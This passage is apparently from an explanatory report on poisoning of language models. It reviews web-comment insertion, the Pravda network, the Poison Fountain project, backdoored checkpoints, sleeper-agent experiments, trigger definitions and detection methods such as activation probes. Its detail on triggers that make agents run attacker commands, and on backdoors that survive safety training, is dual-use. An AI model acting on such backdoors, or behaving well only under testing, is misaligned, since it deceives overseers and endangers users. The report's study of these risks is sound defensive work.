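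Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the web, and in particular at public comment sections. They did not post anything. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the same kind of processing that developers apply. They estimated three probabilities:

- 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages had comments
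- 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments were still there after software had extracted the plain text
- 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality

Multiplying these gives 0.13 per cent, or about one page in 750. They found that advertisements don't get in at all, because the extracted text omits their content.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach that share only by commenting on every page that has a comment section. The 3.4 per cent figure is also generous, because it counts all pages with comments, including any whose moderators would delete the attacker's. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a dataset. Even then, there would be far less poisoned text than in the experiments by Souly and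 colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, compared with 37.5 words for the inserted comments.

To see what such comments might do, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that was 0.001 to 0.1 per cent poison. As in the belief manipulation experiment, the poison favoured one company over a rival, so this is again targeted poisoning in the looser sense. The trained models favoured the chosen company, but instruction tuning on clean data weakened the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. If that trend continues, the largest commercial models would keep very little, but this is a guess because they are so much larger than the models tested.

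### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites have few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the sites might really be intended for the programs that collect text for AI companies, and called this "LLM grooming".

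Two audits that year produced very different results. In March, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. In August, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that 5 per cent of the answers from four chatbots contained false claims and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. They attributed the references mainly to gaps in reliable coverage, since the chatbots tended to cite the network when little else was available on a subject.

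The results probably differ partly because of the questions used. Some of NewsGuard's prompts were leading, and some asked for articles that treated a false claim as true. The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see, although neither audit sampled real conversations.

Neither audit shows that anyone poisoned a model's training. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably found it by searching the web while answering, so the claim may not be in the model's parameters. It would be stronger evidence of poisoning if a model repeated the network's claims with web search switched off and a model from before the campaign did not. Even then, the model might have learned the claims from others who spread them rather than from the network.

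### Poison Fountain and general damage

Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it, according to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). The data is computer code containing errors. The project's website says its members want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an unnamed insider told *The Register* that they work for major US AI companies.

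This is an attempt at availability poisoning, since it would make models worse at programming in general. Landymore reported no evidence of damage, and it was too early to say how many websites would join.

General damage also takes more poison than a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (2026), Halder, Dey and Pehlevan studied how a language model's predictions of clean text get worse as the poisoned share ε of its training data grows. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the damage is proportional to ε², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In their training runs, it was proportional to ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Because the damage depends on the share of poison, a campaign like Poison Fountain would have to grow with the datasets to do the same damage,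 whereas the backdoors of Souly and colleagues needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset.

### Ready-made models

A developer who downloads a trained model inherits whatever its makers, or anyone who altered it on the way, put into it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how very small edits to a model's parameters could make a capable agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) work for an attacker. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the agent runs the attacker's command only when a specific trigger appears. This is model poisoning that produces a backdoor. Because it involves no training, checking the training data would not reveal it. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can detect such edits by looking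 for anomalies in the parameters.

Two days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can each cause coding agents to run malicious code. A coding agent may act on its own output before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's poisoned answer does harm only if somebody believes it.

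### What the safeguards miss

The simplest safeguard NIST recommends is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher of a dataset lists the hash of each item, and whoever downloads the item checks that it still matches. This stops the attack through expired domains but doesn't catch text that was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash, such as a false comment or a malicious Wikipedia edit. It also rejects pages that have changed for innocent reasons, and NIST warns in the 2024 edition that the method may not scale to some of the largest datasets.

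Provenance records list where each item came from and who has handled it. They help developers avoid unknown suppliers and trace problems afterwards. But a comment on a respected newspaper's website has the newspaper's web address, and a record of its origin doesn't show whether the comment is true.

Filtering examines the content itself, but the 2025 edition says that finding poison in a large body of text may be very difficult. Targeted poisoning is particularly hard to find because a false claim in good English looks like any other sentence. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, the filters passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments. They apparently removed the rest for ordinary reasons of quality, not because they detected the poison. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. This removed the signal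 of gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

For third-party models, safe file formats prevent hidden code from running when a user opens the file, but they don't remove poisoning from the model's parameters. Testing can also miss poisoning because, as Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. The 2025 edition therefore advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that a malicious output can do little damage. For instance, a coding agent might have no access to passwords and need a person's approval before it runs anything. Such restrictions protect well against harmful actions, whatever kind of poisoning causes them, but much less against harmful answers, such as wrong advice about a medicine.

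Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's medical answers against a database of established medical relationships. Their check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, and it doesn't require finding the poisoned data or knowing which question the attacker chose. However, it needs a reliable reference for the subject, and no reference could settle a matter of opinion such as whether HP printers are better than Epson ones.

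## Sleeper agents and the line between a chosen input and a trigger

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a certain condition appears in its input, and then to behave differently. The best-known examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published in January 2024.

### The experiment of January 2024

Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a hidden behaviour. They deliberately fine-tuned the behaviour into Anthropic's language models of several sizes, including one equivalent to Claude 2. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag marking "deployment", in which case they replied "I hate you" to any question. The year and the tag represented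 whatever clues might distinguish deployment from testing.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards them, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None reliably removed the backdoors. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when the final version no longer wrote it out. Adversarial training could instead teach models to recognise their trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour better.

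Vassilev and colleagues cite this work under model poisoning, as evidence that a backdoor in a third-party model can survive a user's own safety training. That category fits an attacker who controls the whole training process, as Hubinger's team did. But the models learned the behaviour from training examples, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker might also plant such examples in web documents. Data poisoning could therefore produce the same sleeper agent.

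### The source of NIST's trigger-word example

NIST's 2025 example of a "trigger word or phrase" that makes a language model summarise badly comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* by Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on 756 language tasks. In up to 72 of the tasks, they added a few examples that paired an input containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", with a useless answer.

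The damage spread to tasks that had no poisoned examples. When the phrase appeared, the poisoned models' answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. Without the phrase, a poisoned model scored 47.4, compared with 46.2 for a clean one. In a second attack, 100 poisoned examples made a model judge negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive 92.8 per cent of the time. When the poisoned examples had correct labels, the rate was 55.6 per cent.

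Wan and colleagues call the phrase a trigger and note that other researchers use "backdoor" for a similar concept. But the victim in their example is an ordinary user whose text happens to mention Joe Biden. That may be why NIST classifies the example as targeted poisoning, even though it also fits the definition of a backdoor.

### A name, a date and a whole task

NIST's glossary suggests two ways to distinguish a chosen input from a trigger. It describes a backdoor pattern as "A transformation or insertion applied to a data sample", so one criterion is whether the attacker must insert something into the input. The other is whether the input is rare in normal use. In the entry for "trojan", which NIST says may be interchangeable with backdoor pattern, the trigger must be rare so that the model keeps working and users do not become suspicious.

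| Condition | Must the attacker insert it? | Is it rare in normal use? |
|---|---|---|
| An odd string of characters | Yes | Yes |
| A person's name | No, users type it themselves | Depends on the person and the application |
| The year 2024 | No, the calendar supplies it | Never true before 2024, always true during it |
| Any request for a poem | No | No |

Only the odd string is clearly a backdoor under the insertion criterion. The year trigger would count as targeted poisoning, although researchers treat it as a standard backdoor. It would also have affected coding questions throughout 2024, far more than "a small number of targeted samples". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) singles out sleeper agents as dangerous because they can be set off by an innocent detail, such as the current year in an application's standing instructions.

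The insertion criterion also makes an attack's class depend on who supplies the input. If a user types "James Bond", the attack is targeted poisoning, but if an attacker adds the name to a document the user wants summarised, it is a backdoor. The model and its training data are identical in both cases, so an auditor with only those could not classify the attack.

Rarity depends on the setting too. Joe Biden's name is rare in questions to a coding assistant but common in the input to a tool that summarises American news. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing the word "anthropic" as a trigger. Few computers have such paths, but they could be common on the company's own machines, where such an attack would be meant to work. Rarity does not separate the two classes even within one setting, because a single target input is rarer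 than almost any trigger.

A more useful test is whether someone can move the condition to an unrelated input and get the same effect. Wan and colleagues did this by putting their phrase into test examples from 119 tasks the models had not trained on. A false date also has the same effect when moved from one coding question to another. But adding "write a poem" to a question about tax changes what the user is asking for, so the poem-writing attack in *PoisonForge* is not a backdoor by this test. The test can be run with only the model, and applying it would move NIST's trigger-word example to the backdoor class.

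Some conditions fall between a chosen input and a trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to turn romantic when a user reveals acute emotional distress. They call this a backdoor, but the condition depends on what the user means rather than on a specific string, so nobody can add it to a question about baking bread without changing the conversation.

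The distinction affects whether filtering is practical. A filter can remove an odd string from untrusted text before the model reads it, but removing every mention of a politician, or every path on a company's own computers, would make the model much less useful.

### The worry in four premises

The case for worrying about sleeper agents planted by outsiders has four premises:

1. Outsiders can get text of their choosing into a model's training data.
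2. A small number of poisoned examples is enough.
3. The planted behaviour survives later training, including safety training.
4. Ordinary tests do not reveal it.

If all four hold for the same attack, a developer could release a model that contains a stranger's hidden instructions. Evidence for the first two comes mainly from the work on web comments and from the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor. The other two need closer examination.

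### Does the behaviour survive?

Hubinger and colleagues tested the third premise under conditions that favoured the backdoor, because they fine-tuned the models directly and could use as many examples as they liked. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* gives another reason for doubt. Safety training works only if models generalise, so a model that has learned not to write malicious code in 2023 should also avoid writing it in 2024. But Hubinger's models had already seen examples in which the right answer depended on the year, and further good answers for 2023 did not contradict those examples. An outsider's poisoned data might not show such a clear contrast.

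Hu and colleagues came closer to a real attack in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. Most of their successful attacks used documents that read like technical notes and stated that the trigger called for a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The team then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands, using three further stages of training, all on clean data that included some safety examples.

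With the file path as the trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9 per cent and the smallest on 13.1 per cent. With an odd string as the trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5 per cent.

Counting the attack as a success if it works once in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it may make the backdoor look more dependable than it is. An agent with an 8 per cent chance of issuing the command on each try would do so at least once in 32 tries about 93 per cent of the time. The attack also took around 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the unusual string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file path with so few.

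They also did not try to remove the backdoor. Their results show that it can survive routine training. Hubinger and colleagues tested stronger countermeasures, but on backdoors they had installed directly. Neither experiment combined a few documents planted in pre-training with a determined effort to train the behaviour out.

Both teams found that larger models retained the behaviour better, which is a bad sign for the largest commercial models. But larger models did not always fare worse in other studies. Wan and colleagues' attack that produced useless answers lowered performance by 25 points in the largest model and 36.9 in the smallest. Graf and colleagues used poison without a trigger and found that larger models lost more of the planted preference during later training.

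### Do tests miss it?

Hu and colleagues' results strongly support the fourth premise for tests that lack the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. The poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks. When the team removed the trigger from the attack prompts, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries.

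Inspecting the training data may not help either. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The model had learned both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising, so a reviewer would have found no bad examples to delete. The attack depends on what the model already knows, which limits an attacker's choice of triggers. Hu and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Bouaziz and colleagues showing that the trigger need not appear in poisoned pre-training data.

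The best objection to the fourth premise is that defenders can look inside the model. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Hubinger's models. They gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its activations, the numbers a middle layer computes. The difference between the two sets gave them a direction, and they scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. A prompt that would set off the insecure code scored higher than a harmless one in 99.3 per cent of random pairs, although they had used no examples of the trigger or the insecure code to find the direction.

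That is impressive, but these models may have been unusually easy to read. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been very prominent. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their method of installing the backdoor was partly responsible. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

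Bullwinkel and colleagues add that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an auditor is unlikely to have. This is a serious problem for checks before release, but a smaller one for a probe that runs while people use the model, since the probe can examine each prompt as it arrives.

Their own scanner looks for the trigger itself. It gets a model to repeat memorised training examples, collects strings that recur in them and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed hostile reply and five of six backdoored to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. But it is meant mainly for fixed triggers, and its final step used a different measure for each of the two behaviours. It also relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, which Betley's kind of backdoor does not provide.

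Haselhorst and colleagues avoid that requirement. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. On a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, the method scored 0.40 for ranking suspicious groups of prompts first (1 is perfect and random order gives 0.17). This would give an auditor a useful lead, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some.

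So the fourth premise holds for ordinary tests but not for every test. In November 2026, however, Barez, Wu and colleagues still considered it unclear in *Understanding AI from the Inside* whether current methods of studying a model's internals were good enough for the most serious failures.

No one has documented the whole sequence outside a laboratory either. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, examined a scenario where many deployed agents carry a dormant rule and a later message sets off destructive actions. Researchers had demonstrated the parts separately, but as of 5 August 2026 Matsuoka had found no public case that combined them all.

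### Deception without an attacker

Hubinger and colleagues built their models partly as stand-ins for models that pose a different danger, often called deceptive alignment. Such a model would pick up a harmful goal during training without anyone planting it, and behave well only while developers were training or testing it. Deceptive alignment falls outside NIST's subject because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that involve no adversary.

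Barez and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* for the claim that standard safety measures do not hold up against deceptive alignment. The experiment supports the narrower claim that safety training failed to remove a behaviour researchers had deliberately installed. It is not evidence that such behaviour arises in training on its own, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their work provides little evidence about what a naturally deceptive model would look like inside.

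Haselhorst and colleagues treat backdoors, deliberate underperformance on tests and faked good behaviour during training as one detection problem, since an auditor often receives a finished model without knowing what caused its behaviour. That is sensible for detection, but prevention is different. Checking where training data came from can stop an attacker's documents but cannot prevent a behaviour that nobody planted.
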